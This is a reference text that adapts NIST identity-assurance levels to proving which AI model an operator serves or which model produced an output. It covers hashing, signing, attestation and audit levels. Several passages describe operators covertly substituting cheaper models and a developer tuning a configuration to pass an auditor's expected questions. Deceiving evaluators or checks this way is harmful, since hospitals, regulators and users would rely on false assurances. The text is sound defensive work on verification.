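# Assurance levels for claims about which AI model is running or produced an output

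## Why model names need checking, and how digital identity grades proof

An assurance level is a grade for the strength of the proof behind a claim. Governments and companies have long used these grades in digital identity, where the claim is usually that the person at the other end of a connection is a particular individual. AI models raise a similar problem. People buy, evaluate and regulate models by name, but the name is usually just text that the seller filled in, and the buyer has no easy way to tell whether the named model is running or whether it wrote a given answer.

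### A hospital and a model name

Suppose a hospital wants one-page summaries of long patient records. Its staff try several models on old records, count the mistakes, and choose one that rarely leaves out a drug allergy. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, often many billions of them) and run it. The hospital has no machines large enough to run it, so it buys the summaries from a reseller.

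Several parties now stand between the model and the doctor who reads the summary. The developer trained and released the model. The operator runs it on its own machines and, if the weights are open, may be a company the developer has never dealt with. The reseller is a gateway that passes the hospital's requests to an operator and returns the answers, and it may use different operators on different days. The hospital is the relying party, which acts on the claim about which model wrote the summary and needs to know whether it is true. It receives a field with the model's name alongside each summary, but it can't see anything that happens beyond the reseller.

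Software at the operator or the gateway fills in the model name. Nothing links that name to the computation, so the software can enter the same name whatever model produced the text.

Cost is the plainest reason for the two to differ. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits per weight, takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory. If the operator rounds each weight to 4 bits, the same model takes up 35 gigabytes and runs on fewer or cheaper chips, usually with some loss of accuracy. A smaller model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes even without rounding. An operator who charges for the large model and serves the small one keeps the difference, and can do so for a fraction of requests, or only at busy hours, which makes the practice harder to notice. (Rounding is not always a cheat. The hospital may have agreed to it, and then the question is what exactly the agreement covers.)

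The name can also be wrong when the operator is honest. An engineer may load the wrong release, or write a rule that sends overflow traffic to a second model and then forget about it. An intruder may replace the weight files with an altered copy, which the operator then unknowingly serves. In all these cases the hospital sees the same name as before. Researchers have tested commercial services and found some whose answers do not match the named model, though outside tests seldom reveal the cause.

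The hospital's trial on old records tested one set of weights in one setup, and the hospital can infer little from it about any other. A weaker model might leave out allergies three times as often but write just as fluently, so a doctor reading the summary would have no reason to suspect a problem.

So the hospital has to decide how much proof to ask for and what kind. A check that would catch a forgotten routing rule may be useless against an operator who expects it and prepares for it. Standards bodies have answered this question in detail for verifying people's identities.

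### Proving who someone is

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4), released in final form by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in July 2025, sets out how US federal agencies should establish who is using their online services. Other organisations may also adopt the guidelines. The final version followed almost four years of work, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 public comments.

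The guidelines cover three functions, each with its own scale of three levels. Identity proofing establishes who a person is and is graded by Identity Assurance Level (IAL). Authentication establishes that someone logging in controls the account's credentials and is graded by Authentication Assurance Level (AAL). Federation carries the result from the organisation that did the checking to another that needs it, and the Federation Assurance Level (FAL) grades how safely it does so.

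Identity proofing usually happens once, when a person signs up. The organisation that does it, which NIST calls a credential service provider, has to link the new account to one real person. The proofing volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into resolution, validation and verification.

Resolution means picking out one person. Several users may share a name, so the provider must collect a government identifier, such as a passport or driver's licence number, and normally also collects the full name, date of birth and an address. Validation means checking that the evidence is genuine and the information correct. The provider inspects a document for tampering or checks its digital security features, and compares the details with an authoritative source such as the state office that issued the licence. Verification means confirming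 that the applicant is the rightful owner of the evidence. An agent might compare the applicant's face with the portrait on the licence, or the provider might send a code to the address on record and ask the applicant to type it in.

A stolen passport shows why each step needs its own check. It points to exactly one person and is genuine, so it passes resolution and validation, and only verification can expose the thief. In answers to common questions about the previous revision, NIST (2022) warned that an agency that drops the comparison between face and portrait should not compensate by checking more data against official records, because the extra validation does nothing about the theft of valid evidence.

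The hospital has a similar problem. If the operator shows it an exact copy of the developer's weights, the hospital learns that the operator has the right model, but not whether that model wrote the summaries.

Temoshok and colleagues grade each piece of evidence as FAIR, STRONG or SUPERIOR according to how carefully the issuer checked the person before handing it over, how well a provider can confirm that it is genuine, and whether it can be linked to the applicant.

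FAIR evidence requires a reasonable expectation that the issuer confirmed the holder's identity through formal procedures and delivered the evidence to that person. It must carry the holder's name, a unique identifier such as a reference number, and security features that make it hard to copy. Bank accounts, mobile phone accounts and student cards can qualify.

STRONG evidence comes from an issuer that follows written procedures under recurring oversight by a regulator or a publicly accountable institution. It must also carry a portrait or another biometric, meaning a measurable physical characteristic such as a fingerprint. A physical driver's licence is an example.

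SUPERIOR evidence has two main additional requirements. The issuer must have confirmed the person's physical existence at an attended enrollment session, and it must have digitally signed the data. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has altered the data. US passports and the smart cards that federal employees carry both qualify.

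The strength of evidence depends partly on how the provider checks it. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* requires a provider to check SUPERIOR evidence by verifying the signature and following the chain of keys back to an issuer it already trusts. If the provider cannot do that, it may treat the same document as STRONG, provided the document passes one of the ordinary inspections. A passport whose chip is not read, for example, can count as STRONG but not SUPERIOR.

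The levels combine these strengths as follows.

| Level | Evidence the provider collects | Setting, and link to the applicant | Attacks it should limit or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece: SUPERIOR, STRONG, or FAIR if the provider can validate it digitally or it carries a biometric | Remote or on site, with or without an agent; applicant shows ownership of one piece, for example by returning a code | Mass automated enrolment; invented identities; use of leaked personal data |
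| IAL2 | One SUPERIOR, or two STRONG, or one STRONG plus one FAIR | Same settings; applicant shows ownership of every piece, or of the strongest piece if an agent attends on site | Scaled and targeted attacks; basic forgery and theft of evidence; basic social engineering |
| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | On site only, with a trained agent; provider takes and keeps a biometric sample | Sophisticated attacks; advanced forgery and theft; advanced social engineering; later denial by the applicant |

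Below IAL1 lies the option of no proofing at all, in which the provider may simply accept whatever name the applicant types.

The rest of the table follows from the attacks each level is meant to counter. IAL1 addresses large-scale fraud, such as bots filing benefit claims with stolen personal data or people building credit histories for invented identities. Requiring one validated document per applicant is enough to make this slow and expensive. At IAL2, the attacker may be targeting a particular person with a fake or stolen licence, so the provider requires better evidence and a firmer link between that evidence and the applicant.

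NIST lets a provider verify someone by sending a code by post to an address that the provider has confirmed with an authoritative source. This slows down anyone attacking thousands of accounts but does much less against a relative who opens the mail, so organisations that expect attacks of that sort should offer another method or add further controls. Because the strength of a check depends on the attacker, an identity assurance level (IAL) is best read as a list of the attackers it should protect against.

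IAL3 requires no more paperwork than IAL2, but the applicant must meet a trained agent in person, or use a kiosk that the provider controls while an agent watches by video, and must leave a biometric sample. A forger with excellent documents therefore has to appear in person at a known place, and will find it hard to deny the visit later. The text is inconsistent about proof of ownership. The detailed rules for IAL3 require the applicant to show ownership of the strongest piece of evidence, while the summary table in the same chapter lists all the evidence.

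A higher level also has drawbacks. A person who has lost their papers, or never had any, may fail a check meant to catch impostors. Temoshok and colleagues provide for "trusted referees", trained staff who can weigh such cases individually. NIST advises agencies not to choose the highest level by default, since each step up adds complexity, overhead and ways to fail. An agency should choose a level based on the harm a mistake would do.

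### Proving control of an account

Once Maria Lopez has an account, the provider needs to check at each login that the person controls the authenticator registered to that account, such as a password, a phone app or a small hardware key. It does not need to establish who she is again. NIST says a successful login gives reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the same subject who came before. That assurance holds equally well for an account whose owner nobody has ever identified.

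NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* grade a login by how hard it would be for an attacker to fake. AAL1 gives basic confidence that the person controls the authenticator, and a password alone can satisfy it. AAL2 gives high confidence and requires two different factors, chosen from something the person knows, something they have and something they are. Two passwords do not count, because both are things the person knows. At least one authenticator must also resist replay, so that an attacker who records a login cannot reuse it.

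An attacker can phish even a two-factor login with a fake page that collects the password and six-digit code and passes both to the real site within seconds. A phishing-resistant authenticator prevents this by computing a response that works only for the real site. Services must offer one at AAL2, although members of the public may decline it, and must require one at AAL3.

AAL3 gives very high confidence. The person proves possession of a private key and also supplies a password or unlocks the device with a second factor such as a fingerprint. The key must be non-exportable, meaning it cannot leave the protected hardware that stores it. This rules out passkeys that synchronise between a phone and laptop, since synchronising copies the key. The service stores only the matching public key, which an intruder who breaks in cannot use to log in.

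Confidence in a login also fades with time. NIST recommends that people log in again at least every 30 days at AAL1 and every 24 hours at AAL2, and requires it at least every 12 hours at AAL3. It also recommends ending a session after an hour of inactivity at AAL2 and 15 minutes at AAL3. Checks on AI models go out of date too. If the hospital finds on Monday that the right model is running, the operator can still change the model on Tuesday without changing anything the hospital sees.

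AALs guard against theft of credentials, but NIST states that no level guards against people who deliberately hand their credentials to someone else, because few technical controls can detect it. This gap is tolerable for people because most account holders have good reason to keep their logins to themselves. But an operator that wants to pass off one model as another holds the credentials and would gain by lending them to the substitute.

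### Passing the result to someone else

Many services do none of this checking themselves. When a person uses an employer's login to enter another organisation's website, the employer acts as what NIST calls an identity provider. It authenticates the person and sends the website an assertion, a message stating who has logged in and how. The website, called the relying party, has no direct evidence of the login or of the documents the person showed at enrolment, so it relies on the assertion alone.

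NIST's *Federation Assurance Level (FAL)* sets out what that message must withstand. At FAL1 the identity provider signs the assertion to protect against forgery, and the relying party checks the signature against the key it expects. The assertion must also name each relying party it is meant for, and each may accept it only once. The relying party and the identity provider need no prior arrangement, because the user can establish trust between them on the spot.

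An attacker can misuse even a properly signed assertion. In an injection attack, the attacker captures an assertion elsewhere and submits it in their own session, so that the relying party gives them access to the victim's account. FAL2 requires strong protection against this. Each assertion is valid for only one relying party. The relying party must start the exchange, so that it can treat an unsolicited message as suspicious, and it must agree on terms with the identity provider in advance.

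FAL3 covers the case in which an attacker has taken over the identity provider and can sign any claim about anyone. A better signature would not help, because the attacker's signatures are real. The person must therefore also prove directly to the relying party that they control an authenticator, which gives the relying party evidence that does not rest on the identity provider's word alone. The organisations must also exchange their identifiers manually rather than let their software discover them automatically.

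In the hospital's case, the gateway is the intermediary, relaying a statement about a model that it may not run and may never have examined. The gateway's signature would show that it made the statement and that nobody altered it on the way, which is roughly the protection FAL1 offers. The signature would be just as valid if the gateway were mistaken or if an operator had given it a false model name.

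NIST requires the identity provider to report the levels a transaction actually reached, even when they fall short of what the relying party requested. If neither the assertion nor the prior agreement specifies an IAL, the relying party must treat the account as having none, not even IAL1. The hospital's responses similarly include a model name without any indication of how it was established.

### One login on three scales

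A single login shows why there are three separate scales. Ruth, a pharmacist at a chain of shops, needs to look up prescriptions in the hospital's records system. When the chain hired her, it checked her driver's licence and her bank account, one STRONG piece of evidence and one FAIR, and verified that both were hers, which puts her at IAL2. Each morning she logs in at the chain with a hardware key and a PIN, which meets AAL3. The chain then sends the hospital a signed assertion under FAL2, and the hospital gives her access to the records.

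Enrolment, login and assertions can each fail while the other two are sound. If the chain hired an impostor who passed the identity check with Ruth's stolen papers, the impostor would receive a new hardware key, and the AAL3 login would protect the impostor's access as well as it would have protected Ruth's. If the chain enrolled the real Ruth face to face, with a fingerprint, but gave her only a password, a thief who guessed it would acquire an identity that Ruth had proved to IAL3. Even if enrolment and login are both sound, an attacker may capture an assertion on its way to a badly protected system and use it to open a session in her name, without her papers or her key.

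Ruth's level on one scale does not make up for a weakness on another. If the hospital gave her one combined grade, it would not know which part to fix, and might respond to a stolen password by asking for another identity document.

NIST's *Change Log* shows that the guidelines used one combined four-level scale until 2017, and that the second level was a particular problem. NIST found that an organisation doing that level properly was verifying people's identities to about IAL2 and then protecting their accounts with a password, a combination that made little sense and that a federal order forbade wherever personal information was involved. For logins, the biggest difference between the first and second levels was that the minimum password length rose from six characters to eight.

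The combined scale also forced organisations to collect information they did not need. For example, a patient using a support forum for people with a stigmatised illness may want a secure login without having to show the forum a passport. With separate scales, the forum can require AAL2 and no identity proofing. The combined scale bundled strong logins with proofing, so the forum would have had to collect and protect the details its users most wanted to keep private.

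Because the scales are separate, an ordinary service can also need different levels on each. In one NIST example, a break-in would do little harm, so IAL1 and FAL1 suffice, but users can see personal information, so the service needs AAL2. The required level can also change within one visit. In NIST's example of a dam system, an engineer can view the status after an AAL2 login but needs AAL3 to change the flow of water.

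Electronic identification schemes in the European Union grade proof as low, substantial or high. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015), one grade covers enrolment, credential management, authentication and the provider's organisation. These levels also depend on the attacker's capability, since the login mechanism must resist someone with "enhanced-basic" attack potential at the low level, moderate potential at the substantial level and high potential at the high level.

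None of these levels is available for the hospital's model. The US guidelines apply to human beings, and NIST leaves authentication between machines, and access to the programming interfaces through which the hospital sends its requests, largely outside their scope. NIST renamed the guidelines in 2017 partly to leave room for covering devices and machines in a later revision, but the 2025 revision still does not address them explicitly. The hospital can still borrow the method, starting with the separation of one grade into several. The claim "We use this model" covers the authenticity of some files, the contents of a machine's memory and the origin of each summary, and proving any one of these can leave the others unproven.

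## Stating the claim and choosing the tier it must meet

"We use this model" is too vague to check, because the operator and the hospital could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it is true. The operator may have rounded the weights to 8 bits, or put its own instructions ahead of the hospital's, and still regard the model as the one the hospital ordered. The checker must first reword the claim so that some possible finding would prove it false.

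Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim about an AI system "bound" if a later reader can use the name in it to identify the exact configuration that someone tested. By configuration they mean everything that could materially affect behaviour, including the weights, standing instructions, safety filters, software and hardware. "This model rarely leaves out an allergy" combines two claims. The first is that a certain configuration did well in a test, which the hospital's trial supports. The second is that people who use the name today reach that configuration, and the name alone is not evidence of that.

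The model behind a name can change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the change within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

OpenAI also offers dated model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and documents them as fixed versions. To test whether a customer could confirm this, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses under six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings each time. They recorded a field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind a response. The steadiest name, a dated one, returned 37 different values, and no single value accounted for more than 19% of responses under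 any name. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the names was stable enough to rely on, but the data support only the narrower conclusion that customers can't use the field to confirm a version. OpenAI has not published exactly what makes the field change, and new hardware or serving software might change it while the weights stay the same. The experiment therefore leaves open how often the weights changed, if at all. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

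### Four claims behind one name

A checker can split "We use this model" into four claims. Suppose the model that the hospital chose is named Heron 70B.

An artifact claim is about files. The hospital's might read, "The files with the hashes listed in this contract are the ones the developer released as Heron 70B, version 2, on 3 March." A hash is a short value computed from a file. It changes if any part of the file changes, so anyone who holds the files can recompute the hashes and compare them with those in the contract.

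A lineage claim is about a model's descent. An example is "The developer made Heron 70B by further training its own base model, and used no other organisation's weights."

A deployment claim is about a service over a period: "From 1 June to 31 August, those weights answer every request from the hospital, at 16 or 8 bits per weight, with no instructions added to the hospital's own."

An output claim is about one response: "Those weights produced this summary, from this patient's record and this prompt, on 9 June."

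Proving one claim does not prove the others. For example, even if the operator serves Heron for 99 requests in 100, another model may have written the summary a particular doctor is reading.

The hospital should also keep records that let it re-examine these claims later. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) offers a usable rule, which does not accept a family nickname or a provider's changeable alias as proof of which model ran. The preferred evidence is the identifier the researchers requested, the identifier the provider's system returned, the time, and the address of the service. If the returned identifier is missing, the rule restricts conclusions about a specific model but does not treat the gap as a sign that the wrong one ran. All of this evidence still comes from the provider, so it makes a claim precise but no better proved.

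### What counts as the same model

The deployment claim works only if both sides have agreed which changes leave the model the same. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, write that agreement into the claim. Their method is for coding agents, which are programs that use a model to read, edit and run code. A claim consists of a model M and a finite list of permitted configurations, G = {g₁, …, gₘ}. Each configuration fixes what the operator controls and the customer does not:

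- the sampling settings, which govern how randomly the model picks its words
- the reasoning mode, which governs whether and how much it works through a problem before answering
- the system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions
- the precision, or number of bits per weight

An operator is honest if it serves M in one of the listed configurations for the whole of the check.

Lu and colleagues listed six to nine configurations based on public information, such as the developer's recommended settings. For Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the list included the official 8-bit release, but they treated the official 4-bit release as a substitute. Alibaba released both, and the parties can't tell from the files whether both count as "the model", so they have to decide.

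Customers can't decide which configurations to accept by how closely an agent's behaviour matches the default. Lu and colleagues measured how far an agent's behaviour moved from its default, on a standardised scale. Three of the permitted configurations of Qwen3.5-27B had median distances between 4.6 and 13.5, while three altered versions of its weights had medians between 1.7 and 3.1. A customer who accepted whatever behaved most like the default would have rejected honest operators and accepted the altered weights.

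If the list permits only one configuration, a test is likely to wrongly flag honest operators, as Lu and colleagues found. But a checker must rule out every listed configuration before rejecting the service, so each extra entry gives a substituted model another configuration it could pass as. Their definition also assumes that the operator stays in one configuration during the check. If the hospital's operator lowers the precision at busy hours, the contract needs to specify whether it may switch.

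The table shows how the hospital might treat the common cases. Its middle column applies Cisco's rules on when two models are related, which the next part explains.

| What changed | Related to Heron under Cisco's rules? | Same model under the hospital's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: a byte-identical copy | Yes | Yes |
| Quantized version (weights rounded to fewer bits) | Yes | Only at a precision the claim lists |
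| Fine-tune (further training on new data) | Yes | No |
| Merge (weights averaged with another model's) | Yes | No |
| Distilled model (a new model trained to imitate Heron) | Yes | No |
| Smaller Heron, trained separately | No | No |
| New system prompt, same weights | Weights unchanged | Only if the claim allows it |
| Name now points to a newer version | Depends on how the developer made it | No |

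A fine-tune may serve the hospital better than the original, for instance if someone trained it on clinical notes, but it is still a different model, so the hospital would have to repeat its trial and write a new claim. The same applies to a merge, however slight. When Lu and colleagues blended Devstral, an open-weight coding model, with a quarter or less of its predecessor, the agent's behaviour changed less than it did under the permitted changes, and every method they tried did badly at detecting the blend. The definition should not depend on what tests can detect, because a substitution would then become legitimate if it were subtle enough.

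### When two models are related

Lineage raises a looser question than sameness, because a model can descend from another and differ from it a great deal. Cisco, the networking and security company, has published a set of rules for answering it, the Model Provenance Constitution. Under these rules two models are related only if a causal chain of derivation connects their trained weights. Any of five conditions is enough:

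- someone started training one model from the other's trained weights
- someone distilled one from the other
- someone applied a mechanical change, such as quantizing, pruning, merging or converting the format
- one is an exact copy of the other
- some sequence of these steps connects them

Cisco also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not make two models related, including a shared design, vocabulary or training objective. Under these rules, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are unrelated despite their shared name. So an operator who replaces Heron 70B with Heron 8B may be serving a model that shares no weights with the original.

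Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Models don't have passports* that formal distillation creates a link between the two models but that training on text generated by another model currently does not, although in both cases the new model learns from the older one's outputs. A relying party worried about inherited behaviour, such as a bias, may want to ask about both.

Chang and colleagues also show why a publisher's name is poor evidence of descent. They examined 46 models that NVIDIA published under its Nemotron brand. According to the release documents, 27 started from weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, nine from Meta's Llama, and ten from NVIDIA's own. For each model, the researchers found the 100 models in a large catalogue that behaved most like it. Qwen models made up 28.1% of these neighbours for the Qwen-based group, 20.4% for the NVIDIA-based group and 3.9% for the Llama-based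 group, compared with 14.9% of the whole catalogue. A second method, which compared weights, ranked the groups in the same order but put the NVIDIA-based group almost exactly at the catalogue average. One explanation is that the NVIDIA-based models picked up Qwen-like behaviour from training on text generated by Qwen models, but the study could not separate this from differences between the two methods and catalogues.

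Cisco distinguishes descent, which either happened or did not, from a similarity score, which is only a sign of descent and may weaken with each modification. Cisco's comparison tool, the Model Provenance Kit, got 107 of 111 test pairs right. All four errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into 4 narrower layers, which the rules count as descent but the tool can't detect. The tool's quick first stage also treats identical architecture specifications as enough to call two models related, which seems to conflict with the rule that a shared design does not prove descent.

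Evidence that two models are related doesn't show which one is the parent either, as *Witness Overlap* (2026) points out. A developer accused of copying could reply that the other developer copied from them, and the similarity scores alone would not refute this.

To conclude firmly that one model descends from another, Cisco accepts official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the weight files (by matching hashes or repeating the derivation, for example), or authoritative third-party analysis. A developer could meet the documentation requirement by lying, and many developers provide no documentation. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, the field for naming a parent is optional and unverified, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models there have no stated parent.

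Cisco's rules label a pair independent when the evidence is ambiguous, because a false link can set off a licensing accusation or a security alert, while further review should catch a missed link. That is sensible for a company making accusations. But for a hospital asking whether Heron inherited a known security flaw, a missed link is the dangerous error and there may be no further review, so the hospital should record an unclear case as unclear.

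### How NIST chooses a level

Once the claim is precise, the relying party has to decide how much proof to demand. NIST's method for deciding this in digital identity starts from the harm a mistake would do.

An organisation first describes its online service, the groups that use it and everyone who could suffer if an impostor got in, including people who never use it, such as residents who drink water from a plant with online controls. It then considers at least five kinds of harm: damage to its mission, loss of trust or reputation, unauthorised access to information, financial harm, and harm to life, health or the environment. It rates each as low (limited), moderate (serious) or high (severe to catastrophic). For example, a health effect is low if it passes by itself or with minor treatment, and high if it could mean severe injury or death.

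The organisation combines the ratings for each group of users, for example by taking the highest. On the scales for proofing and login, a low result points to level 1, a moderate one to level 2 and a high one to level 3. For federation, a high result can mean FAL2 or FAL3, and the organisation must assess the danger of a compromised identity provider before choosing. The service can skip proofing if accepting what people say about themselves would do insignificant harm.

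This is only a starting point. The organisation next considers the harm the checks themselves might do, such as shutting out legitimate users or collecting too much personal data, and the threats specific to its setting. It may then move the level up or down. If it can't apply a required control, it may substitute a compensating control that addresses the same risk. In NIST's example, a payment service whose users lack strong identity documents could accept weaker ones and review transactions more strictly. The organisation records the initial and final levels, its reasons and the remaining risk in a Digital Identity Acceptance Statement, and keeps reviewing the decision.

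### A working scale for models

The four tiers below apply to claims about models. Like the IALs, each is defined by the deception it should withstand. They are a working scale drawn up for this reference and have no official standing.

Tier 0 is only the claimant's word and gives no protection against deception. Tier 1 adds other evidence, good enough to expose careless mislabelling or a low-effort substitution by someone who hopes nobody will check. At Tier 2, an identified party makes a statement about the exact weights that others can check cryptographically. Outsiders can't forge or alter the statement, but it is reliable only if that party is honest and its keys are secure. Tier 3 evidence holds even if the operator tries to deceive, under stated assumptions about hardware or cryptography.

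| Claim | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact: these files are the developer's release | Name on the download page or in the contract | File hashes match values the developer published elsewhere | Developer's signature covers the hashes, and the operator signs a statement that its copy matches | Relying party checks the developer's signature against files in its own hands, or a protected chip does so |
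| Lineage: this model does, or does not, descend from that one | Model description names a parent, or none | Comparison of weights or behaviour fits the stated descent | Developer signs a record naming the parent's hash and the method | Relying party repeats the derivation and gets the same files, or checks a cryptographic proof of training |
| Deployment: this service runs these weights as agreed | Model name in the contract or response | Relying party's own tests match a reference copy in a permitted configuration | Operator signs a statement of the weights' hash, the configuration and the period | Hardware attestation: a report signed by a key built into a chip, showing what a protected environment loaded |
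| Output: these weights wrote this response | Model name beside the text | Text is statistically likely under the claimed weights, or carries the expected watermark | Operator signs each response together with its prompt and the weights' hash | Attested hardware signs the response, or a proof or recomputation confirms it |

Each kind of claim gets its own tier because strong proof about the files doesn't make up for weak proof about the service. NIST separated its three scales for the same reason. Each tier is also less certain than a NIST Identity Assurance Level (IAL) to include all the protection of the one below.

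Most of the cells at Tiers 2 and 3 depend on the operator's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, found only one defence of this kind that a customer can run alone, a statistical comparison of the service's answers with those from a reference copy of the weights. For a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, the survey says the customer can only compare the service's answers with its past ones, which can reveal a change. A customer who buys a closed model through a gateway can also compare the gateway's answers with those from the developer's own service, as Lu and colleagues do, but a match shows only that the two services behave alike.

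Negative lineage claims, such as the claim that Heron does not descend from some other model, are especially hard to raise above Tier 1. The developer would have to account for Heron's whole training history, and a signed record of that history still depends on the developer's honesty.

As a starting rule, a relying party can accept Tier 0 if a false claim would do no significant harm, and ask for Tier 1 if the harm would be limited or Tier 2 if it would be serious. If the harm could be severe, the choice between Tier 2 and Tier 3 depends on whether the signer might be deceiving the relying party, as in NIST's reasoning about federation.

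### A hobbyist, a hospital and an evaluator

A hobbyist uses a cheap hosted model to write adventure stories. If the operator serves a smaller model instead, the stories get duller and the hobbyist loses a few dollars, so Tier 0 is enough for the deployment and output claims. If the hobbyist downloads the model to run at home, the artifact claim matters more, because a tampered download could put the computer at risk. Comparing a hash takes a few minutes at most, so Tier 1 is a reasonable minimum for that claim.

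The potential harm is severe, since a summary that omits an allergy could kill a patient. The incentive to lie differs by claim. The developer has little reason to sign the wrong files as Heron, so Tier 2 is enough for the artifact claim. The operator would gain by serving a cheaper model and would also sign any Tier 2 statement about its service, so the deployment claim needs at least Tier 3. A false lineage claim would not change how Heron performed in the trial, so the hospital might accept Tier 1 for that claim.

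For the output claim, Tier 2 would help after an accident because the operator couldn't deny having said that Heron wrote the summary. The signature wouldn't prove that Heron did write it.

If no operator offers Tier 3 at an affordable price, the hospital could adjust its requirement by accepting Tier 2, running its own unannounced tests, and having the prescribing software check allergies directly against the patient's record. The allergy check would remove much of the harm from a substitution, though it wouldn't prevent one. The hospital should document these choices and the remaining risk, as NIST requires of agencies. It should also rate each use separately, since the same service might draft the staff newsletter, where Tier 0 would be fine.

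An evaluator might test a developer's closed model before release and report that it refuses to help with dangerous chemistry. Regulators and the public will read the report as describing the released model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how that reading can be wrong even when nobody is dishonest, because the developer may update the service without changing its name. An auditor must then repeat the tests on a fixed schedule or treat every use as possibly involving an untested system. Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a developer that changes the configuration and tunes the new one to give the old answers to the questions it expects an auditor to ask.

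Tier 1 tests are weak against such a developer, and Tier 2 signatures are weaker still, because the developer is also the operator and signs its own statements. The evaluator's deployment claim therefore needs two Tier 3 hardware reports. The first has to show which weights answered the test questions, because the evaluator never holds the weights and a hash supplied by the developer could belong to any set of files. The second has to show the same hash, in an agreed configuration, in the public service. Once published, the hash works as a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. If the developer won't provide the reports, the evaluator can still publish, but the finding should cover only the service as it stood on the dates of the test.

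### AI Assurance Levels grade audits of companies

The evaluator's work comes close to another published scale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The authors abbreviate the name to AAL and acknowledge that the clash with NIST's Authentication Assurance Levels is accidental. (C2PA, a standard for labelling the origin of media files, has assurance levels of its own, which are different again.)

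| AI Assurance Level | Duration and access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system, plus some non-public information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable |
| 2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
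| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; also surprise inspections and tests of hardware | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

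Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level as a baseline for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend the moderate level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon.

The scale resembles the working tiers in that audits at its two lower levels may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, while its two higher levels are for cases where the company may be trying to deceive the auditor. But the scale grades the auditor's confidence in a conclusion about the company's safety and security practices. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing one model in isolation can give a false picture of the company, because risk comes from the way its models, computing hardware and management interact,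 and because it may run models internally that the public never sees. A high AI Assurance Level doesn't necessarily mean the company's practices are good, since an auditor could be highly confident that the safeguards are poor.

Such an audit covers more than model identity. At the moderate level, auditors develop statistical signatures to confirm that the models they examined match the deployed ones, which would be Tier 1 evidence for a deployment claim. Hardware attestation, the usual route to Tier 3, appears only at the very high level. An evaluator may therefore need Tier 3 evidence for one deployment claim from a company that is years away from passing an audit at that level, and could reasonably ask for that evidence separately.

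The scale doesn't address the hospital's doubt, which is about the operator. An audit of Heron's developer would examine that company's models, hardware and decisions, but not the operator.

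## Signatures on model files and on API responses

The hospital wants Tier 2 evidence that its operator holds the files the developer released as Heron 70B. Published hashes alone are not enough, because an intruder who can replace the weights on a download page can often replace the hashes listed beside them. If the developer signs the hashes, the intruder also needs the developer's key or signing account.

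### How a developer signs a model

NVIDIA and IBM sign models with tools built around OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced in June 2025. The signature sits in a separate file, so the developer does not have to alter the model's files (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

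The signing program first computes a hash of each file in the release. Heron's release might contain 30 files of weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model reads) and a chat template (which arranges the user's messages and any standing instructions into the text the model receives). The program can hash several files at once and can hash very large files in portions.

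The program then lists every file with its hash in a manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that the developer sign the manifest instead of each file, so that a downloader doesn't have to keep many files and signatures matched. The program writes the manifest in a fixed form, so that the same list always produces the same bytes. It may also compute a single hash from the manifest, called the root hash, which the hospital's contract could use to identify the whole release.

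Next, the program signs the manifest with a private key. If anyone later changes a weight file or its entry in the manifest, the check fails.

A public key does not identify its owner, so the developer also has to show whose key it is. It can do this with a certificate, in which an authority that downloaders already trust links the key to the developer. The developer must then guard the private key for months or years, because a thief who copies it can sign anything in the developer's name. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, avoids the long-lived key. An employee logs in to an account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that account. According to the documentation for Sigstore's signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), employees can use Google, GitHub or Microsoft accounts, and some automated build systems can sign under their own identities.

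Sigstore records each signing in a transparency log, a public list whose entries can't be removed. The log doesn't prevent false signings, but it makes them hard to hide because the developer can watch it for signings in its name that it did not make. A developer that signs with its own long-term key doesn't get this record automatically.

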